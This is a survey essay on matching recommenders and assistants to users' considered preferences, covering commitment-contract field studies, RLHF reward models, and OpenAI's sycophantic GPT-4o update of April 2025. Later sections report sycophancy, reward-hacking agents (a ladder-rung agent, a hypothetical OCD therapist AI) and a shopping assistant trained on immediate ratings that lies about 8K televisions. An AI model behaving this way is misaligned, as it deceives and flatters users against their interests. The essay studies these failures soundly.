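A video platform has a harder job than the assistant, because it doesn't see her lock the phone away. Kleinberg and colleagues use their model of an impulsive self and a forward-looking self to show how far session length can mislead a platform. Four numbers matter:

- *v* is the average value of a video to her forward-looking self while she is still interested.
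- *W* is what she could have got from doing something else in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that she is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one whether or not she is still interested.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* moreishness, after the quality in potato chips that makes people reach for another. If she uses the app at all, then on average:

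Videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first part covers the videos she wants and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. The unwanted videos bring her nothing and cost her *W* each. Suppose that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so that she wants five videos on average. The platform then gradually makes its videos more moreish:

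| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Her sessions double in length while her benefit falls to zero. If *p* rises any further, her forward-looking self expects a loss and she stops using the app. A platform that measures only session length will see steady improvement until she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform changes only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

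The platform could also have reached ten videos by making them more interesting. With *q* at 0.9 and *p* at 0, she would watch ten on average and gain 10 units. The platform couldn't tell this case from the bottom row of the table by session length alone. Moreishness also isn't always harmful. If the videos that hook her are also better, then as moreishness increases, her benefit may at first rise along with session length, and fall only once moreishness is too high.

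In this model, the impulsive self controls how long she stays, but the forward-looking self decides whether to open the app. Her visits should therefore reveal more about her considered preferences than the length of her sessions does. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Arpit Agarwal and colleagues take up this idea by treating return visits as a signal of lasting value. They try to separate that value from engagement using a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events happen.

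*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a similar process. After consuming an item, a user returns more often if its value to her exceeds a threshold, and less often if it doesn't. On these rules alone, consistently good recommendations would make her return ever more often, without limit. The model therefore adds a level of interest that falls with long use, which gives a platform a reason to suggest a break.

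Return visits are a better signal than session length if the user decides calmly whether to come back. But the viewer comes back every night because getting into bed makes her think of the app. Timing might help a little, since a craving could bring her back within minutes, while a good lecture might bring her back at the weekend for the next one. A bedtime habit can last for years, though, and could look like lasting value in a log of visits. The signal is least reliable for people who have trouble staying away, whom the platform most needs to identify.

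### Choices compared with written instructions

An assistant can ask for instructions, which a platform rarely does. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people convey their preferences better through instructions or through choices. The researchers recruited American adults online and excluded those whose instructions were uninformative or included pasted text, which left 267 for the analysis. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. The agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so participants had a reason to take care.

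For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using the language model Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one agent the 13 earlier choices and the other only the written instructions.

| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
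| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Choices did only three points better than the written instructions, and two well-chosen questions were enough to match the instructions. The third row suggests that words can convey nearly all the information in the choices, but that people have trouble finding the right ones. Claude's descriptions were also over six times as long as the participants' own. When the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its descriptions did no better than the participants' instructions.

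People differed widely around this average. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. People didn't know which group they were in. Among those for whom one method worked better, 56% handed their decisions to the better agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Choices had the largest advantage among people who often showed inconsistencies like Savage's. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But some of them might, like Savage, reject their own choices on reflection, and then their instructions could be the better guide to what they want.

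The experiment can't settle this, because it scored both agents by how well they predicted further choices. That is a fair test for lotteries, if we assume that people choose between them calmly, but it would be a poor one for the viewer. If she wrote "get me to bed by eleven" and then watched videos until one, an agent trained on her viewing habits would score much better than one that followed her instructions. Ellis and Huang leave present bias to future research and acknowledge that it would make a person's true preferences unclear.

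They also gave some agents both the choices and the instructions. When the two favored different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. If this carried over to bedtimes, the model the viewer used could partly determine whether her assistant followed what she said or what she usually did.

### Questions that make people reflect

Participants in the lottery study had to find the right words without help, but a machine could ask questions that help people work out what they think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tests such a chat system, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment.

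In the larger of two trials, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a simulated farmer was behaving respectfully toward its neighbours. The farmer could pick apples and collect garbage in four adjoining orchards, one of which it owned. The system showed each person a few varied examples and asked why the farmer's behaviour was or wasn't respectful. A language model then guessed what the person was paying attention to, such as whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider, such as whether it took other people's apples. The person replied and could revise earlier answers. The system then asked about the example for which its prediction was least certain. Afterwards, a language model used the whole conversation to predict the person's verdicts on new examples.

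The conversations averaged 16 minutes. The predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective exchange and 50% for guessing. In the second trial, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash, and accuracy was 65% with the exchange and 53% without it. The size of that improvement is very uncertain with so few people, and the 95% interval ran from 4 to 27 points.

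Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 30 labelled examples from each person. In the orchard, these networks reached only 59%, even though the conversations had covered only four examples. For the car crashes, a network given a list of each crash's features reached 79% and did much better than the dialogue. Dialogue therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce and nobody knows in advance which features matter to a person. This was true of respect, where participants mentioned 12 different features of the farmer's behaviour and only two people relied on the same set.

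It is less clear that reflection caused the improvement. According to Blair, Larson and Law's earlier account, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), the version without reflection used only what people had written before the reflective exchange, so it had less information. Asking people to write more might have helped by itself. Only seven of the 21 people in the orchard trial revised their answers, and only one of the nine in the crash trial did. Blair and colleagues think the questions can help people explain their views even when their views don't change.

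Several participants said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. They labelled the test examples after the conversation, so a system that talked someone into caring about garbage would get credit for predicting that they cared about it. Researchers could check for this by randomly assigning people to groups that receive different suggestions, then asking for their verdicts again a month later. If the groups still disagreed, the suggestions would have shaped people's preferences as well as uncovering them.

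The viewer's assistant might ask her at breakfast whether she would miss her friends if she always went to bed at eleven. The question could help her realise why Thursdays matter to her, or it could give her a respectable excuse for staying up. Her later choices would offer some evidence of which it did. If she keeps Thursdays free for her friends and still locks the phone away on other nights, the question probably uncovered something she already cared about. If she starts citing her friends on nights when she scrolls alone, it probably gave her an excuse.

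## How well can people be steered toward what they prefer on reflection?

Once we know that the viewer wants to be asleep by eleven, we still have to help her get to bed. Economists have tested ways to help people act on such preferences in field experiments on saving, smoking and exercise. Four measures help in judging the results. Take-up is the share of people offered help who accept it, and follow-through is the share of those people who then do what they signed up to do. Persistence is how long the change lasts. Later endorsement is whether people who have tried the help want it again.

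People who accept a lock are probably more eager to change than people who refuse one, so most of these experiments compare everyone who was offered a lock with everyone who wasn't. The average effects below therefore include people who turned the offer down.

### Locking savings away

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), a rural bank in the southern Philippines offered 710 existing or former clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account. Marketers visited another 466 clients to encourage them to save in ordinary accounts, and a control group of 469 received neither the offer nor the encouragement.

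Of the clients who got the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. Most of them also paid for a locked money box to which only the bank had a key. Only two of the 202 signed up for automatic transfers, though people in focus groups had said they would want them. Many of the clients said they didn't use their ordinary accounts regularly enough for this.

After a year, average bank balances had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients who received the offer than in the control group. That is roughly 80% of what those clients had held at the start, but the estimate is imprecise and only just distinguishable from zero. Compared with clients who had only a visit from marketers, the difference was 288 pesos and could easily have been chance. A few large savers can distort these averages, but clients with the offer were also 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to have increased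 their balance, and about 6 points more likely than clients who had only a visit. Both of these differences in likelihood are statistically significant.

Many clients did not follow through. Half of the accounts never received anything beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos (about two dollars), and only six of the 62 clients who had chosen a target balance reached it within the year. Later endorsement looks much stronger, because owners rolled over 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date. But many of these accounts presumably held only the opening deposit, and rolling over two dollars may be weak evidence that a client endorsed the commitment.

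### Penalties that are too small

*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) tested a contract that committed people to making regular deposits, whereas a locked account only stops them from taking money out. Marketers offered 913 people in low-income areas of the same Philippine island a free ordinary account and help with a savings plan for something like school fees or house repairs. A randomly chosen half could then make the plan binding by agreeing to pay in a fixed amount every week or fortnight. If they fell three payments behind, the bank would close the account and give a penalty to charity. Clients set the penalty, above a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos. A quarter of the sample could open a locked account like the one in the earlier study, and the rest got no further offer.

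Of the people offered each option, 27% took the binding plan and 42% took the locked account. By the date when people had planned to spend their savings, about four months later on average, the offer of a binding plan had raised bank savings by 429 pesos, and the offer of a locked account had raised them by 148 pesos. The control group had saved 27 pesos.

But 55% of the clients who signed up for the binding plan defaulted and paid a penalty, typically about a day's wage. Nearly half the defaulters lost everything in the account. Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation that helped run the study, points out that the programme looks like a success only if one compares the groups' total savings.

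Of the 63 clients who defaulted, 35 stopped right after the opening deposit, whereas emergencies such as a child's illness or a lost job would have spread the defaults over the months. Those 35 were 31% of all clients, but in John's survey only about 3% of people had an emergency in a given week. Emergencies could still explain some of the defaults.

John thinks many clients chose penalties that were too small to work, and 80% chose the minimum. The viewer makes the same mistake if she overestimates her β and sets her forfeit too low. To measure how well people knew their own weakness, John asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant meals to use over two years, and to say how many they would ideally eat in the first year and how many they would be tempted to eat. Among people whose answers to other questions showed present bias, those who reported little temptation were more likely to sign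 up and then default. Those who reported more temptation tended not to sign up, or to choose larger penalties if they did.

These are correlations, and the measure of present bias was rough. Clients with less say over their household's money also defaulted more often, so some may have discovered that their families objected to losing part of the budget every week. Neither these clients nor the present-biased ones had foreseen how the contract would go, but a larger penalty would have helped only those who were struggling with self-control.

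At the end of the study, John invited clients to order the account again. Ordering required a lot of paperwork, which discouraged people from saying yes just to be polite. About 65% of the successful clients ordered it, compared with 29% of the defaulters. The successful clients who declined may have had nothing else to save for.

It is hard to say whether the offer did more good than harm. John calculates that the 51 successful clients could have reimbursed every penalty by paying 223 pesos each, about 8% of their average savings goal. Reaching the goal may well have been worth more than that to them, but nobody reimbursed the defaulters.

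John also collected results from other studies of commitment contracts. In many of them, fewer than half of the people who signed did what they had committed to do.

| What people committed to | Took it up | Followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a coming tax refund into a locked account | 37% | 43% |
| Paying in advance for doctor's visits about high blood pressure | 14% | 34% (went at least once) |
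| Losing money if they went 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% |
| Betting on their own weight loss | Study covered only people who had bet | 20% |
| Making payments to themselves depend on a sobriety test | 49% when this cost nothing, 32% when it did | 63% |

A person who fails to meet the terms of a contract may still have benefited, for example by drinking less for a few weeks. The table also covers only contracts that make a temptation more expensive. A device that removes the temptation altogether makes follow-through automatic. If the viewer's phone is locked in a drawer, she can't watch videos on it, so it doesn't matter whether she can judge how large a forfeit she needs.

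### Quitting for longer than the contract

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, studied what happens after a penalty ends. Bank staff in the Philippines gave 2,000 smokers a pamphlet about quitting and offered 781 of them a contract. Smokers who signed would deposit money in an account for six months, usually through a collector who visited weekly, and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Two of the three researchers disclosed ties to a website that offers similar contracts.

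Only 11% signed. They put in about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. About two-thirds of them failed the test.

The bank arranged the six-month test weeks in advance, so a smoker could pass it by stopping for a few days. The researchers relied more on a second test at twelve months, which came with a day or two's notice and no money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass this test than the control group, of whom 9% to 15% passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who didn't take the test. In the largest wave of the study, the bank found only 64% of participants.

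The effect is surprisingly large given how few people signed. An increase of 3.4 percentage points among 781 smokers would mean about 27 extra people passing, but only 21 signers passed at twelve months, and some of them would have quit anyway. Giné and colleagues mention that the offer itself may have encouraged people who turned it down. The true effect may also be smaller than their estimate, which has a wide margin of error.

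Individual successes often didn't last, whatever the average effect. Of the 29 people who passed at six months, 14 passed again at twelve. The researchers later interviewed three people who had signed the contract. One worked in a bar where customers kept offering her free cigarettes. She resisted for about a year because she was afraid of losing her savings, then relapsed and was smoking about 20 a day. The other two still didn't smoke, but both believed they would have quit eventually without the contract.

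### Signing up for opposite goals

So far, signing a commitment contract has seemed to show self-knowledge, even when people misjudge the penalty. Ashraf and colleagues found some support for this among women. Those who were impatient about money now but patient about money later were 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account. There was no clear link among men.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons for doubt. The researchers studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest for four weeks. Members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited at least 8 times. They faced the same choice for 12 and 16 visits. A member can only lose money by choosing the conditional payment, so she would presumably choose it to motivate herself. For 8 visits, 64% chose it, compared with 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. Randomly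 assigning some members the 12-visit condition increased their attendance by about 3.5 visits.

Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they visited the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose these contracts, though it is hard to see why anyone would want an incentive to go less. About half of the people who committed to more visits also committed to fewer. The researchers checked that people hadn't mixed up the two offers or stopped paying attention. They think people find such contracts hard to value and make errors in both directions. If so, some members probably also chose the contract for more visits by mistake, even though it looks sensible.

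Some members saw how often they had gone in the past and learned that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits. This information made them more realistic about themselves and less likely to commit to going more. The sophisticated planner described earlier wanted a lock because it was sure to work, but making $80 conditional on visits may not get someone to the gym. Someone who knows that she will probably miss the target is wise to take the money without the condition.

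Using a model of present bias, Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55 for going to the gym, but members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. This gap suggests that people greatly underestimate their present bias. The bias was also much stronger than Imai and colleagues found for dull tasks, where β was about 0.9. In the model, members who took a contract for more visits ended up worse off by $8 to $19 on average, even after counting the benefits of the exercise. Some missed the target and lost the $80, while others put off going and then crammed too many visits into the end of the month.

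A payment for each visit avoids both problems, since missing a day loses only one payment and there is no target to rush toward. In the model, paying everyone per visit did considerably more good than offering contracts that raised attendance by the same amount. Similarly, the viewer might do better with a small reward for each early night than with a large one for twenty early nights in a month.

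### Prompts and defaults

All of these contracts require people to sign up, and most don't, whereas prompts and defaults reach nearly everyone. The smoking study included a prompt, a wallet-sized card with a picture of a blackened lung, rotten teeth, a premature baby or a child on a respirator. The bank offered the cards to 603 smokers, and over 99% took one. A year later, 40% remembered the card and knew where it was, and 6% said they were using it to avoid smoking. The cards had no detectable effect on quitting. That nearly everyone accepts a prompt is therefore little evidence that it works, and the viewer's bedtime reminder could also fail if she stops noticing it.

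A default works even on people who aren't paying attention, because it determines what happens if they do nothing. The best-known example is in the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account. Under automatic enrolment, an employer puts a share of each new employee's pay into the account unless the employee opts out. Under automatic escalation, that share also rises each year by default.

Early results for automatic enrolment were impressive, partly because studies measured participation. A graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that far more employees participated under automatic enrolment. But it also shows that about 55% of the employees hired before the change had joined by their second month, and about 80% by their twentieth. So for many people, the default brought forward a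 decision they would have made anyway.

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared employees hired before and after nine 401(k) plans introduced these policies, and accounted for three things that shrink their effect on savings. People change jobs often, sometimes before they have the right to keep their employer's contributions. When they leave, they withdraw a large share of their savings. Many also opt out of escalation, and only 40% of those with the escalation default accepted the first increase.

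Over the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income and automatic escalation by another 0.3%. For someone earning $50,000 a year, that is $300 and $150 a year. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* shows how much such estimates depend on counting what employees actually did. At firms that introduced both policies together, the estimated gain was 3.5% of income under optimistic assumptions and 0.8% under realistic ones.

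An effect of this size may still be worth having, since a default costs little and covers a whole workforce. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, a 2022 US law requires most newly established 401(k) plans to include both automatic enrolment and automatic escalation.

However, staying enrolled doesn't show that an employee endorses the plan, since they may never have read the letter about it. Opting out isn't always a failure of self-control either. Someone with expensive credit card debt might reasonably pay that off before saving more for retirement. Withdrawals are just as ambiguous, because one person may need the money for rent between jobs while another spends it on a holiday and regrets it.

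Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow plan gives better evidence of what employees want, because they have to choose to join. They agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises, and can leave later by filling in a form. Ashraf and colleagues report that people in the plan went from saving 3.5% of their income to 13.6% over 40 months. These employees had volunteered, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the plan. But they decided when both the sacrifice and the benefit were in the future, and most stayed in the plan when the pay rises came.

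### What predicts success

Early behaviour predicts fairly well who will fail. More than half of the defaulters in John's study made no payment after the first. In the smoking study, people who failed soon stopped making deposits, and by the halfway point only about one in ten of them made a deposit in a given week. An assistant could therefore tell within a week or two whether an arrangement was working for the viewer, and suggest a different one before she had lost much.

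Regular contact with another person may help too. When the smoking contract came with a weekly visit from a collector, 12% of smokers signed, compared with 4% when they had to go to the bank. One smoker who quit said the visits were a useful reminder. But Giné and colleagues can't separate the effect of the visits on smoking from that of the money at risk.

The size of the stakes matters relative to the difficulty of the goal. In one of the studies John reviewed, which had high follow-through, the researchers set large stakes and the participants chose cautious targets. The viewer might start by promising to be in bed by half past eleven, with a forfeit she would really mind.

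### Whether the target was the right one

Most of these studies assume that people would be better off saving more, smoking less or exercising more. That is usually plausible, especially for smoking, but it doesn't show what each person prefers on reflection.

The smoking study came close to measuring what smokers preferred on reflection. Before making any offer, bank staff asked people whether they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives, and 73% of the smokers who would be offered the contract said yes. Only 18% wanted to stop now. Among those who signed, the figures were 86% and 29%, so most people who staked money on quitting within six months had not said they wanted to quit right away. They may have seen the contract as a way to do something they would otherwise keep postponing, or a persuasive marketer may have talked them into it. A quick street survey can't distinguish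 these explanations.

In the first savings study, clients named their own goals, and 47% were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a village fiesta. Families in the area often borrow at high interest to pay for fiestas, so saving in advance could spare them a debt. On reflection, some might also prefer to have a smaller party and pay for another term of school. The researchers measured success by the balance in the account, so they didn't need to determine which use of the money clients would prefer on reflection.

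Carrera and colleagues devised a more direct test. If a gym member expects to make eight visits next month, an offer of an extra dollar per visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she values it at more than that, she must also want the extra visits the money would encourage. On average, members valued each additional future visit at between $1.78 and $3.00. Because they answered in advance, momentary reluctance to exercise had little influence on their answers. The answers could still reflect guilt or a mistaken idea of what exercise would do for them, so they are evidence, but not proof, of a considered preference.

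Carrera and colleagues found no relationship between a member's value on this test and whether they signed a commitment contract. If the contracts had attracted the people who most wanted to change, members with a high value should have been more likely to sign.

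## Assistants trained on immediate or later judgments

Developers train an AI assistant partly on people's ratings of its answers, so its behavior depends partly on what people like, whereas a lock on a drawer works the same way whether or not its owner likes it. If the viewer rates her assistant at eleven at night, she may reward it for letting her stay up, but at breakfast she may reward it for having sent her to bed.

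### From a rating to an assistant's behaviour

Suppose she tells the assistant at eleven that she has had a hard day, and asks whether another hour of videos would matter. It could answer that she has earned a break, or remind her about the morning meeting and how she felt after her last late night. Developers often teach assistants which answer to give through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

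1. People see two answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, until its scores predict people's choices well.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The second step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one, given in Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), is the same formula that programs use to infer values from choices that include some mistakes. Under this formula, people choose an answer that scores one point higher than the alternative 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher 88% of the time. So if 73 people in 100 prefer to hear that they have earned a break, the reward model will score that answer about one point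 higher.

The first step records people's momentary reactions, because they usually choose as soon as they have read the answers. The later steps add no information about how people felt afterward. The third step can exaggerate the momentary reaction, since it searches for whatever scores highest. If people slightly prefer warm answers, the assistant may become much warmer than any answer they compared.

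### Satisfaction now or a forecast

People sometimes rate an answer by what they expect it to lead to, rather than by how pleasant it is to read. The viewer might choose the reminder at eleven because she expects to be glad of it tomorrow. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, distinguish the reward of a situation, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which includes what it is likely to lead to. They imagine Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

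A considered preference takes the future into account, but if ratings include a forecast, an assistant can earn points for steps toward a goal that it never reaches. This is because the usual formula treats whatever people favour as rewarding in itself. Something like this happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A reward model trained on human feedback gave points for being near the top of the ladder, and the agent trained on it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

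Marklund and colleagues show how bad the result can be with an example that has only three situations. The agent waits in the first, earning 0 points a turn. It can then go through an unpleasant second situation worth −1 point to reach a goal worth many points, after which it has to wait again. If the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 100 turns on average, an agent that keeps repeating this cycle earns 99 points every 102 turns, or about 0.97 a turn.

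Now suppose the reward model gives the unpleasant step 5 points because people know where it leads. Under this reward model, staying on that step forever earns 5 points a turn, while going round earns 105 points every 102 turns, or about 1.03 a turn. The trained agent therefore stays put and actually gets −1 a turn, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, mixing even a tiny share of value into the reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The proof doesn't cover more realistic settings, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can repeat a step more easily than it can reach the goal.

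They illustrate the worry with an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If a reward model gave the AI points for each short success, it could score best by asking for one-minute successes indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming. Similarly, an assistant that earned points whenever the viewer promised to go to bed might get many promises from her while she still slept very little.

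Van Roy describes a remedy that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. It scores a sequence of events by adding up the rewards along the way and then adding the value of the situation at the end:

Score = *r*(*s*₀) + *r*(*s*₁) + … + *r*(*s*ₜ₋₁) + *V*(*s*ₜ)

A program can learn from people's choices both what they find rewarding and how much reward they expect later. A developer could then keep what people find rewarding and replace their forecasts with better ones. This helps when people look ahead and the program misreads them, but it can't supply forecasts if people made none.

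### Telling people how to judge

Developers could instead tell people which standard to use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle collects coins on its way across a map to a destination. Participants learned how the game awarded points, then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers wanted some participants to judge a route by the points it had collected so far, and others by how good its decisions were. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination can do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

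Showing people the relevant numbers moved their choices toward either standard, and so did teaching them to work out the numbers themselves, with ten people in each group. In a new game, the training still worked for counting points but not for judging decisions, perhaps because the calculation for judging decisions was tiring. But people without this training already judged mostly by the quality of the decisions, so there was less to improve.

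The simplest method was to change the question from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices slightly toward counting points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to promote a third standard moved people significantly toward the decision-making standard instead.

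Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied small groups playing a game with known points and did not test answers from a chatbot. Their results suggest that a developer should test a question before relying on it. If asked at eleven, "Which answer will you be glad of tomorrow?", the viewer might just decide that she'll be glad she relaxed, and the question would then fail to reach her considered preference.

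### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was so sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

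The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed.

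OpenAI also had some warning, because some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because its standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. When users press a button to show that they enjoyed an answer, the developer learns very little about whether the advice was good.

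OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version the day after that. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics looked good. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that the rate of sycophantic replies on a test designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%.

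OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at that launch, and so many users objected that the company restored access for paying subscribers within days. Some may have missed the flattery. But others had used the model for months and liked its tone or had built their work around it, so dismissing their objections as momentary would be a mistake.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed people's comparisons of answers, which had been collected to train assistants. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

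*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. A sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Some of these people may have been in the right, and the experiments can't show how they would have rated the advice a month later, once they knew whether the relationship had recovered.

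### Rating answers after the consequences

A developer could ask for ratings once people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, avoids the wait by simulating the outcome. After the assistant answers, a simulated user decides what to do, and a second program works out what happens next. Someone then rates the answer.

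They tested the method mainly on a shopping assistant. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products. The assistant could see each product's price and eight features, and customers had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues measured how well a customer really did as follows:

- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer whose product failed the requirement scored −1.
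- A customer whose product met the requirement scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. The assistant says that one does, and the customer is 95% sure it is telling the truth. If a suitable purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one scores −1, she expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, so she gives the assistant a good rating. If it had answered honestly, she would have bought nothing, for a score of 0. Once she has the television at home, the lie scores −1, which is worse than the 0 for honesty.

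In the main experiments, a large language model played the customers, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. It supplied 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice, 10,000 of them for training, and the researchers set aside another 1,200 cases for testing. When they trained an assistant on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their real score fell below zero, which means the customers would have done better to buy nothing. When the researchers trained another on ratings made after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and the real score rose together. In one example, the first assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the second correctly said that none did.

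The pattern also appeared in restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. Hindsight training on shopping also made the assistant more truthful on general tests of honesty and accuracy, whereas training on immediate ratings lowered its scores. In a separate online study with real people, the hindsight method improved participants' results and satisfaction.

The method can work even if the simulation is inaccurate. When the viewer rates an answer at eleven, she relies on her beliefs about tomorrow, and a persuasive assistant can change those. The simulator makes its prediction without seeing the assistant's answer, so although it might overestimate how tired she will be, the assistant can't improve its rating by telling it that five hours of sleep is enough.

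But hindsight is unusually easy to apply in a shop, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. The viewer's simulator would have to predict how tired she will be, how much she will have enjoyed the videos and how she will weigh the two. If its developer assumed that late nights are bad, the ratings would reflect the developer's opinion of her evenings instead of her own.

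### Asking real people later

As an alternative to simulation, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* to collect ratings from the same people over time, and they built a browser extension called BITE to do it. After a conversation with a chatbot about a practical matter such as travel or homework, BITE prompts the user for a rating. When an email on the same topic arrives and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the answer again and prompts the user for a new rating.

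Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them, with an average gap of 44 hours. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32 and raising it in 8. One participant had passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy with complete confidence, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. Another found that a travel plan had been useful for choosing sights but unreliable about hotel prices.

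The drop in trust was only just statistically significant (*p* = .045). The changes in relevance, accuracy, clarity and perceived harm were not, and with five comparisons, one result at that level could easily be chance. The questions may also have made people more critical, and one participant said they had. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight bias could explain some of the changes. They treat the email only as a reason to ask again, since it doesn't prove that anyone acted on the chatbot's answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues showed that developers can collect later ratings, but didn't use them to train an assistant.

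Anyone who trained an assistant on later judgments would have to wait for them. Two days is long enough to discover that a policy has been repealed, but advice about a career may take years to judge, and by then the developer will have replaced the assistant that gave it. People also drop out before giving a later judgment. BITE got no second rating for 111 of its 182 conversations, and people who return to an answer may differ from those who don't.

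Later ratings are also noisy, because many other things affect how a day turns out. Suppose a reminder at eleven raises the viewer's chance of waking up rested from 50% to 55%. A developer would need to compare about 1,600 mornings after a reminder with another 1,600 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With fewer mornings, she might mistake the effects of a neighbour's party or a cancelled meeting for effects of the assistant.

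Deciding which answer deserves the credit is even harder. If she has forty conversations with the assistant in a month and sleeps better by the end, a developer can't tell from her rating of the month which conversation helped. The participant with the travel plan followed only part of it and checked other services, so even a single good trip would have had several causes. Simulation helps because a developer can rerun the same evening with one answer changed, but only to the extent that the simulator models her accurately.

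### When the assistant changes the judge

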